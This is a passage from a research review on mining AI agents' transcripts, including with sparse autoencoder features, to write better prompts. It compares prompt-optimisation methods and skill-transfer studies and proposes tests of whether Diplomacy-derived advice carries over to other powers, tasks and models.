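| MIPROv2 | Searches over instructions and demonstrations | 44.1 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 72.9 |
| SIMBA | Adds rules and demonstrations step by step | 44.1 | 71.7 | 50.7 | 72.9 |
| InferRules | Writes rules and keeps the best set | 44.6 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 71.4 |
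| BootstrapFewShot | Tries different demonstrations | 49.3 | 70.0 | 49.7 | 71.0 |
| Single reflection | Rewrites the prompt once after reading 30 runs | 52.9 | 21.0 | 57.3 | 72.4 |

Across all budgets and benchmarks, Semantic Feature Analysis scored 12.4 points above the original agent (interval 6.9 to 17.9) and 3.1 above GEPA (0.8 to 5.4). Its 2.8-point lead over MIPROv2 could be due to chance. The single reflection ranked second on IFBench and HoVer, but on HotpotQA it roughly halved the original agent's score.

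The average gain of 12.4 points is a poor guide to the gain on a new task. More than half of it comes from HotpotQA, and the published interval was calculated as if the three budgets on each benchmark were independent, although they share the same test questions and the same original score. Averaging over budgets gives one gain for each of the four benchmarks, 13.4, 26.0, 3.3 and 7.1 points. An interval calculated from these four gains extends from about −3 to 28 points.

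Part of the HotpotQA gain may also come from fixing the answer format, which one line in a prompt can do. In 45% of the failed training runs, the agent had the right answer but surrounded it with explanation, and none of the successful runs had this problem.

The budgets favour the method too, because David and colleagues based them on the cost of the method's own analysis and left out the cost of the transcripts it started from. On GAIA, where one attempt costs about $0.22, all five search methods returned the original prompt unchanged at the lowest budget. But this handicap for the search methods is realistic for Diplomacy, where each game is expensive and the mined transcripts already exist. The groups of sixteen games from identical conditions would also suit the method. It did poorly on HotpotQA when it had only one run of each task, because it couldn't compare a success with a failure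 on the same question.

### What the feature analysis contributed

David and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using gpt-oss-120b instead of Claude as the agent. In one version, the language model that writes the corrections received the labelled outputs and the current prompt but none of the features, tree rules or success rates. The full method scored 3.0 points higher on average than this version. This is close to the missing SAE comparison, since both versions used the same transcripts and only one had features.

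The evidence for those 3.0 points is weak. The difference was 7.8 points on HotpotQA but only 2.3, 1.4 and 0.5 on the other benchmarks. The average is also not much larger than the two-point variation between repeated tests of the same rules.

Their method includes a check that skips the corrections when the tree predicts success poorly on held-out runs. Turning this check off raised the average score by 5.9 points, so the final system didn't use it. Corrections can apparently help even when the features behind them don't reliably separate success from failure. Some of the benefit may come from the language model's prior knowledge of good prompts rather than from the features, as in Melcer and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers.

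If features accounted for a similar share of the gain in Diplomacy, roughly a quarter, they would add about 1.4 points. Detecting that difference between two prompts would take about 550 games per prompt, assuming scores vary as much as they did with the ten patterns.

### A coding agent with a folder of transcripts

A simpler method is to give the transcripts to a coding agent and ask it for better instructions. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) call this Coding-Agent Skill Distillation in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, a file of trajectories and a short request to extract rules that would make a future agent more accurate and efficient. They did not tell it how to analyse the file.

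In 24 logged sessions, the coding agent made 816 tool calls. It used 184 to calculate statistics over all the trajectories and 510 to read individual ones, often switching between the two. For instance, it might find that a category of task nearly always failed, then read examples to see why. In one set of customer-service transcripts, it found that 123 of 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact duplicates, a count that a language model reading a few transcripts at a time would struggle to produce.

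The agent receiving the rules was GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning turned off. These are its success rates when GEPA and the coding agent had the same pool of tasks:

| Benchmark | No added rules | GEPA | Coding agent's rules | No added rules, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 56.7% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 71.3% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
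| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 17.5% | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3% | 60.7% | 51.3% | 61.3% |

The coding agent's rules raised the average by 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA, and each set cost about $1.60 to produce. The two methods effectively tied on retail, and GEPA was clearly better on spreadsheets. With extra validation tasks, GEPA also did better on retail, at 46.7%.

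GEPA did not improve on the telecom baseline, even with the extra tasks. It scored slightly lower, but by less than the usual variation between runs. Singh and colleagues trace one failure to a tool call missing from the transcripts. To restore a customer's service, the agent had to fix a phone setting and take payment for an overdue bill, but it never called the payment tool in any of the 50 trajectories. Only the coding agent's prompt included a rule about the bill. A search for active SAE features would probably have missed this too, because a call the agent never makes doesn't activate any features.

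In an earlier round of the study, Singh and colleagues tested whether transcripts from a stronger agent lead to better rules. They derived one set of rules from transcripts without reasoning and another from a pool that included transcripts with reasoning. Reasoning improved the agent's own results on all four benchmarks, but including those transcripts did not consistently improve the rules. Rules from the pool with reasoning did better on retail (45.8% against 40.8%) but much worse on spreadsheets (46.0% against 56.0%), and averaged 51.4% against 52.2% for rules from transcripts without reasoning.

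This result suggests that an untrained agent's failures can be as informative as a better agent's successes. A coding agent given only the untrained model's Diplomacy games would therefore be a serious and inexpensive alternative to the SAE pipeline. The result doesn't settle whether a trained agent's transcripts are worth mining, because turning on reasoning is not the same as training an agent.

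### SAEs against simple baselines

Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on narrower jobs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods detect a concept in a text and how well they make a model express it. They used 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 models. The detection score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

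| Method | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |

The large gap between the two SAE rows suggests that labels were a major source of error. The SAE had a feature that tracked most concepts well, but often its label didn't match the concept. This matters for Diplomacy because the prompt writer relies on the label. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

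Word counts did surprisingly well, partly because language models wrote the test passages and tend to reuse the same words. The word counts and the difference between averages also needed labelled examples of each concept. Someone mining transcripts has no such examples until they know what to look for, so AxBench doesn't test whether SAEs are good at discovery. It does suggest using an SAE to find a candidate pattern, such as ultimatums, and then a language model to count it.

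The other half of AxBench tests steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes. Wu and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. Steering with SAE features scored 0.165, while asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this test was unfair to SAEs. When they chose and labelled features with supervision, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of training. But LoRA scored 0.615 in the original test, well below prompting. For someone who already knows which behaviour they want, a prompt therefore looks like a better way to get it than steering with a feature.

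SAEs have a similar record as inputs to a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on ordinary activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs had looked better in some studies that gave the ordinary classifier only the last token of a text. Much of this apparent advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifier use the whole text.

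Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary classifier when the target is already known. They see a stronger case for SAEs in open-ended discovery, or when researchers can reuse the same features for many questions.

### Counts and rare patterns

The best evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a reader model in the same way as the Diplomacy study. They used an SAE-based method and two methods based only on a language model to list differences between collections of text, such as different models' answers to the same prompts. A language model then checked how often each proposed property appeared. The differences proposed by the SAE-based method were bigger on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The savings were greatest with many collections, because the SAE processes each text once and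 the results can be reused.

To see which method would find rare patterns, they also added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations by looking for features that appeared together unusually often despite having unrelated labels. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

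A language model that reads only a sample of transcripts has even less chance. If a manoeuvre appears in 1% of Diplomacy games, it appears in about nine of the 900 that Yan and colleagues analysed. The chance that 30 randomly chosen games contain none of them is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

An SAE reads every token of all 900 games, so it can pick up all nine, provided it has a suitable feature.

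Finding a rare manoeuvre is much easier than showing that it helps. Suppose a manoeuvre appears in nine games, and all nine are in the better half by score. A useless manoeuvre would have a 1 in 512 chance of doing this, so among 10,000 equally rare, useless features, about 20 would look just as good. A coding agent that had thought to look for the manoeuvre would have the same nine games to judge from, but would get fewer false alarms because it would test fewer patterns.

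Jiang and colleagues' comparison may also overstate the SAE's advantage in Diplomacy. All their texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, while a Diplomacy trajectory has about 50,000. Their language-model methods also didn't use code to count things across the whole collection, whereas Singh and colleagues' coding agent did. Code can easily count tool calls and repeated messages, but it's worse at recognising ultimatums that are worded differently. Features might therefore help a coding agent most by adding counts of behaviour that is hard to find by keyword search.

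### Using features to choose demonstrations

*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improves a model's results by using the model's own internal features to choose which worked examples to show it before it answers a question.

They began with 64 questions and tried 32 random sets of examples with each. The utility $U$ of a set is how much it improves the model's preference for the right answer, compared with showing no examples. Hao and colleagues then compared every pair of sets for the same question. If $\Delta U$ is the difference in utility between two sets and $\Delta A_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activation, the feature's score is

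$$S_j = \frac{\sum \Delta U\,\Delta A_j}{n\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta A_j) + \varepsilon}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, 31,744 in this case, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature gets a high score if it tends to be more active with the more useful set. Comparing sets within one question keeps hard and easy questions from distorting the result, just as comparing games within a group removes the effect of training step.

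The method then selects examples that resemble the new question, giving more weight to the features with the highest positive or negative scores. With four examples per question, Gemma 2 2B averaged 77.3% on four classification tasks. Replacing the SAE features with the model's raw activations lowered this to 73.4%. On GSM8K, a Llama model averaged 51.4% with this method and 48.3% with the best rival method.

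It's less clear that choosing the right features made the difference. Hao and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy when they compared examples using only the selected features, 72.1% using randomly selected features, and 74.7% using ordinary similarity across all SAE features. Their full method combines this ordinary similarity with the selected features. They don't report a test that combines it with random features instead, which would show how much the selection adds.

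In principle, the same approach could choose excerpts for the Diplomacy prompt, which Yan and colleagues drew at random. But it requires an SAE for the untrained agent itself, and it would take a lot of computation. Scoring 32 sets of examples on 64 questions took 2,048 quick calculations. In Diplomacy, each calculation would be a full game with a noisy score, unless researchers used a shorter test, such as whether a neighbour accepts an offer in a saved position.

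### What the text leaves out

Features from the trained agent's own activations, however, may reflect considerations that the agent never writes down, because those activations depend on its weights as well as on the text. For example, an agent might decide to betray England several turns before its diary or messages suggest it.

But a prompt writer may rarely need this hidden information. Singh and colleagues' coding agent wrote rules that were just as good, on average, when the transcripts contained no reasoning, because the actions and results showed what had gone wrong. Activations would be more useful where the actions are ambiguous. For example, if France leaves Burgundy empty, it may be keeping a promise, setting a trap or making a mistake, and the right advice for an untrained agent depends on which it is.

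## Whether the gain carries over to other tasks and models

Yan and colleagues tested their prompt under nearly the same conditions that had produced the transcripts. The agent played the same game as the same power, France, and the untrained Qwen3 model was probably the one the trained agent had started from. They acknowledge studying only one environment and leave others to future work. The published gain could therefore reflect anything from a general lesson about negotiation to a few useful facts about playing France.

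Much of the added text makes sense only for France. Nineteen of the thirty excerpts name a province, and eleven of these mention Burgundy, which lies between France and Germany. The rules are less specific, since only the one about Germany names a country or province. If the rules contributed to the gain at all, a prompt with only the rules is more likely to help elsewhere.

### A ladder of tests

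Researchers can find out how far the gain extends by changing one condition at a time, starting with the smallest change:

| What changes | If the gain persists | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | The first result was probably not luck | The first result was luck, or the true gain is small |
| The power, for example Turkey | The advice is useful beyond France's position | The gain came from French borders and openings |
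| The opponents | The advice works on several kinds of player | The advice exploited one model's habits |
| The model that receives the prompt | The gain does not depend on one model | The new model can't follow the advice, or already behaves that way |
| The game, for example bargaining over a house sale | The advice is about negotiation in general | The advice is about Diplomacy |
| The whole task, for example repairing spreadsheets | The prompt probably has a general effect unrelated to negotiation | This is the expected result |

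Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the later ones. The prompt could help Qwen3 play Turkey but fail to help another model play France. Each test should therefore change only one thing from the original set-up. It also needs its own games with the standard prompt for comparison, because some powers and models score higher than others to begin with.

If an agent playing Turkey received the French prompt unchanged and did not improve, the reason would be unclear. The rules might be sound, but the prompt would also contain thirty excerpts about another country's war. For a second version of the prompt, a language model could rewrite the text for Turkey, replacing Germany with a neighbour that threatens Turkey early. For a third, the same model could write advice for Turkey without seeing the mined patterns, to test whether the patterns contributed anything.

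The choice of opponents matters more in Diplomacy than in most tasks because one player's gain is usually another's loss. In the trial, only France had the new prompt. If all seven players had it, France's advantage might vanish even if every rule in the prompt were good advice. An agent that will face opponents that also have good prompts needs to be tested against such opponents.

### Reading a transfer table

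To build a transfer table, researchers mine a separate set of rules on each task, then try every set on every task. These invented numbers show three possible outcomes. Each number is the percentage gain over the standard prompt's score on the same task.

| Outcome | Rules mined on | Tested on Diplomacy | Tested on house sales | Tested on spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt effect | Diplomacy | **6** | 4 | 4 |
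| | House sales | 6 | **5** | 4 |
| | Spreadsheets | 6 | 6 | **4** |
| Task-specific knowledge | Diplomacy | **9** | 1 | −1 |
| | House sales | 0 | **8** | 1 |
| | Spreadsheets | −1 | 0 | **7** |
| Real transfer | Diplomacy | **9** | 6 | 0 |
| | House sales | 5 | **8** | 1 |
| | Spreadsheets | 0 | 0 | **7** |

The bold cells on the diagonal show rules tested on the task they came from. If $g_{ij}$ is the gain from rules mined on task $i$ and tested on task $j$, the advantage of using a task's own rules is

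$$\Delta = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i} g_{ii} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}$$

This comparison is fair even if some tasks are easier to improve or some rules are better written. An easy task raises every score in its column, and a good set of rules raises every score in its row. Each row and column has one cell on the diagonal and two off it, so these differences cancel out. The differences can be large. For example, Semantic Feature Analysis gained 26 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on another.

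With a general prompt effect, $\Delta$ is 5 − 5 = 0, because rules from any source work equally well. Generic advice written without any transcripts would probably work as well. With task-specific knowledge, $\Delta$ is 8 − 0 = 8. With real transfer it is 8 − 2 = 6, which is too close to 8 for $\Delta$ alone to separate these two cases. The evidence for transfer is that the two cells connecting the negotiation tasks average 5.5, while the four cells pairing spreadsheets with another task average 0.25.

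Those two cells are also the hardest to measure. With $n$ runs per cell and a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of $\Delta$ is $s/\sqrt{2n}$. If $s$ is 20% of the standard score, about what it was with the new prompt in the Diplomacy trial, 50 runs per cell give a standard error of 2 points, which is enough to distinguish a $\Delta$ of 0 from a $\Delta$ of 6. But with 50 runs of the standard prompt on each task, the average of the two negotiation cells has a standard error of 2.8 points, so even a gain of 5.5 would be uncertain.

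Filling the table with SAE-mined rules would also require training an agent for every task, which would take a lot of compute. A sensible first version would use rules mined from untrained agents' transcripts, to test whether written lessons from one of these tasks help on another at all.

### Other ways of passing on what a system has learned

Chess offers a precedent for finding concepts inside a trained system and teaching them to another player. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for ideas that strong human players might not know. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rated lower, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that separated them:

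$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of the other line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours a direction that uses few parts of the network.

The researchers then checked whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They picked a version that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This check removed 97.6% of the concepts, and a check for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest.

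Each student trained on either positions for one concept or random positions from AlphaZero's games, and took tests on both kinds. Training on a concept helped most on that concept, but also helped on random positions. Students trained on random positions improved less on both tests. The concept positions therefore seem to have taught some general chess skill as well as the concept itself.

Finally, four grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied its analysis, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

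| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. If the puzzles were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Some of the student networks had studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmasters did, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second round.

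Unlike the Diplomacy trial, the chess study gave learners positions with AlphaZero's moves, and nobody had to describe a concept in words. The student network's weights also changed as it learned, whereas an untrained agent has only its prompt. The study covered only chess, so it doesn't test transfer to another task.

Its filter would still be useful for Diplomacy. Researchers could put one rule at a time in the untrained agent's prompt, show it saved positions from the trained agent's games, and check whether its messages and orders become more like the trained agent's. They could then drop rules that make no difference before playing full games. This test measures imitation, so a rule that encouraged duplicate messages might pass. The researchers would still have to judge whether each behaviour is worth copying.

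Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, transferred behaviour by steering activations. They studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained to reason at length. Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation (imitating a stronger model's written reasoning), and one with both.

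For each pair, a small SAE sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. The researchers then trained a vector for each kind of step. Adding that vector to the base model's activations made the model more likely to take that step. The base model wrote the answer to each problem while the thinking model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

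They measured the share of the gap between the two models that this hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

With Qwen2.5-32B and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, the base model scored 69.5% on the GSM8K school problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, a recovery of 94%. Across three sets of mathematics problems, recovery averaged 76% for the four reinforcement-learning pairs. The published results give an average of only 8.5% for the four distilled pairs. (Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches their results if the model trained by both methods is included.)

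These results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, which fits Akgül and colleagues' finding that such training mostly selects among options the model already has. This is encouraging for advice taken from the Diplomacy agent, which also learned by reinforcement learning. But for the pairs with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recovery on the two harder sets of problems was only 49% to 60%.

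The timing of the steering also mattered. In tests on two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while steering at random positions recovered −8% for the smaller pair and 28% for the larger. A prompt can describe a behaviour, but the untrained agent has to decide when to use it. In this study the trained model made that decision throughout the answer, so the results don't show what the base model could do alone. Each vector also belonged to a single base model, and all the tests were in mathematics.

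### Written lessons on a different task

The authors of some studies claim more transfer than they measure. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* has a comparison labelled "cross-domain transferability", but the team used each set of lessons only in the domain it came from. Arranged as a transfer table, its results with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus leave two cells empty:

| Source of the lessons | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | WebWalkerQA (web search) |
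|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 73.3% | Not tested |
| Web searches | Not tested | 67.8% |

The cells that would show transfer are empty, but the comparison does show a practical advantage of prompts. A Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning scored 18.3% on the web questions, compared with 31.9% for the original model. Lessons in a prompt can't cause this kind of lasting damage, because the user can remove them before the next task.

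In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested lessons from one task on another. Their agents had to solve simulated physics puzzles by placing a ball to set off a chain of collisions. A language model reviewed the attempts and wrote reusable instructions, called "skills", along with a list of common mistakes. On one level, agents succeeded 50.0% of the time with skills from that level, 9.3% with a similar amount of text from another level, and 12.0% with no skills. This resembles the task-specific outcome in the invented table.

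The skills worked better when a language model adapted them first. For a harder level called "catapult", the model read the skills from three easier levels and a description of the new one. It removed details such as coordinates and rewrote the remaining principles to fit the new level. The adapted skills raised Claude Sonnet's success rate from 11% to 44%. Skills learned on catapult itself raised it to 82.7%, so the adapted skills provided 46% of that gain, even though they were written without any attempts at the level.

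The two experiments used different levels, so they can't prove that rewriting made the difference. The language model might also have written useful advice from the description of catapult alone, and testing such advice would be a good control. Still, the results support testing a rewritten prompt for Turkey alongside the French original. These skills also had an advantage over the Diplomacy patterns because they came from an agent's deliberate experiments and recorded failures as well as successes.

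A much smaller change in the task can make lessons harmful. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), agents refined a skill for handling PDF files while working in one of two professional roles. The refined skill helped in the role it came from but lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other. Both roles used the same kind of file, so tasks that look similar may still need different advice.

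Whether transfer succeeds can depend on what researchers measure. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) compared giving robot-controlling agents a skill for the task at hand with letting them choose up to three relevant skills, including some from other tasks. With the wider choice, GPT-5.6 Sol's average time fell from 39.9 to 35.9 minutes, but its success rate on the first attempt fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often on the first attempt but took slightly longer. The two conditions differed in the number of skills as well as their source, so the effect of using skills from other tasks remains unclear.

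Some measures of transfer show only that an agent used the material. *SkillCraft* (2026) moved skills between easy and hard versions of tasks, and the transferred skills typically ran successfully 97% to 100% of the time. A skill can run successfully without improving the answer, so a transfer test has to measure the score too.

### Written lessons in a different model

There is more evidence on moving written lessons between models. In *SkillGen*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare an agent's successes with its failures and write a skill from the differences. The skills raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 10.1 percentage points for each of the eight models tested, and the researchers report that skills written for one model also transferred to others.

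Their method also separates two effects that an average combines. For $m$ tasks, it counts the failures that the skill repairs, $n_{01}$, and the successes that it breaks, $n_{10}$:

$$\text{net effect} = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{m}$$

Suppose a skill repairs 12 of 100 tasks and breaks 10 for one model, while for another it repairs 2 and breaks none. Both models gain 2 points. The skill barely affected the second model but changed many of the first model's results, and rewriting the skill's harmful parts might give the first model a much larger gain. An agent's results also vary between identical runs, so researchers should run the standard prompt twice to see how many repairs and breakages occur without a skill.

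The same instructions often help weaker models less. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a skill can greatly improve a strong model's results while barely improving a weak model's, or even worsening them. They suggest that the strong model fills in steps that the instructions leave out. Their method finds where the two models' sequences of steps diverge and revises the skill accordingly. The revised skills raised the weak model's success rate, helped the strong model too, and carried over to a related new task.

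The Diplomacy rule on ultimatums also leaves out such steps, so a weaker model might send an ultimatum with no army nearby. If the prompt fails with such a model, researchers should try spelling out the steps before concluding that the pattern doesn't transfer.

The Youtu-Agent Team similarly argues that its method needs a capable model, but part of its evidence is very weak. When the team added lessons to QwQ-32B, a smaller model, its accuracy on a set of 51 web questions fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, or from 14 correct answers to 13. When the model had three tries at each question, the lessons improved its results by one question.

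Comparing final scores without a baseline can also overstate or understate transfer. *SkillAdam* (2026) tested skills developed with GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.4-mini without changing them. The smaller model averaged 67.8% and retained, on average, 81.3% of the larger model's performance. With skills from a rival method, it averaged 63.1% and retained 76.2%. This is reasonable evidence that SkillAdam's skills suited the smaller model better than the rival method's.

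But retention can look high even if a skill does nothing. Suppose a skill raises a strong model's score from 60% to 80%, while a weaker model scores 56% with or without it. The weaker model "retains" 70% of the strong model's performance, yet it has gained nothing. A better measure is the share of the gain that carries over:

$$\frac{\text{weak with skill} - \text{weak without}}{\text{strong with skill} - \text{strong without}}$$

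In this example, the share is 0 / 20 = 0. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline to study transfer between tasks, comparing each agent with skills to the same agent without them.

The source of the transcripts also matters. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills based on several models' transcripts scored 73.1% when other models used them, while skills based on a single model's transcripts scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. Weaker models were better sources than stronger ones, perhaps because their mistakes were informative. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that transcripts with reasoning didn't produce better rules.

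For Diplomacy, this suggests mining games played by several models, including weak players. A behaviour that separates good games from bad ones for all of them is less likely to be specific to Qwen3, so it is a better candidate for a prompt that other models will use.

The first test on new models could include one weaker and one stronger than Qwen3, each playing France against the original opponents. If the gain doesn't carry over, counting a model's specific offers and credible threats with and without the patterns in its prompt would help explain why. The model may already make such offers and threats, ignore the advice, or follow advice that doesn't suit it.
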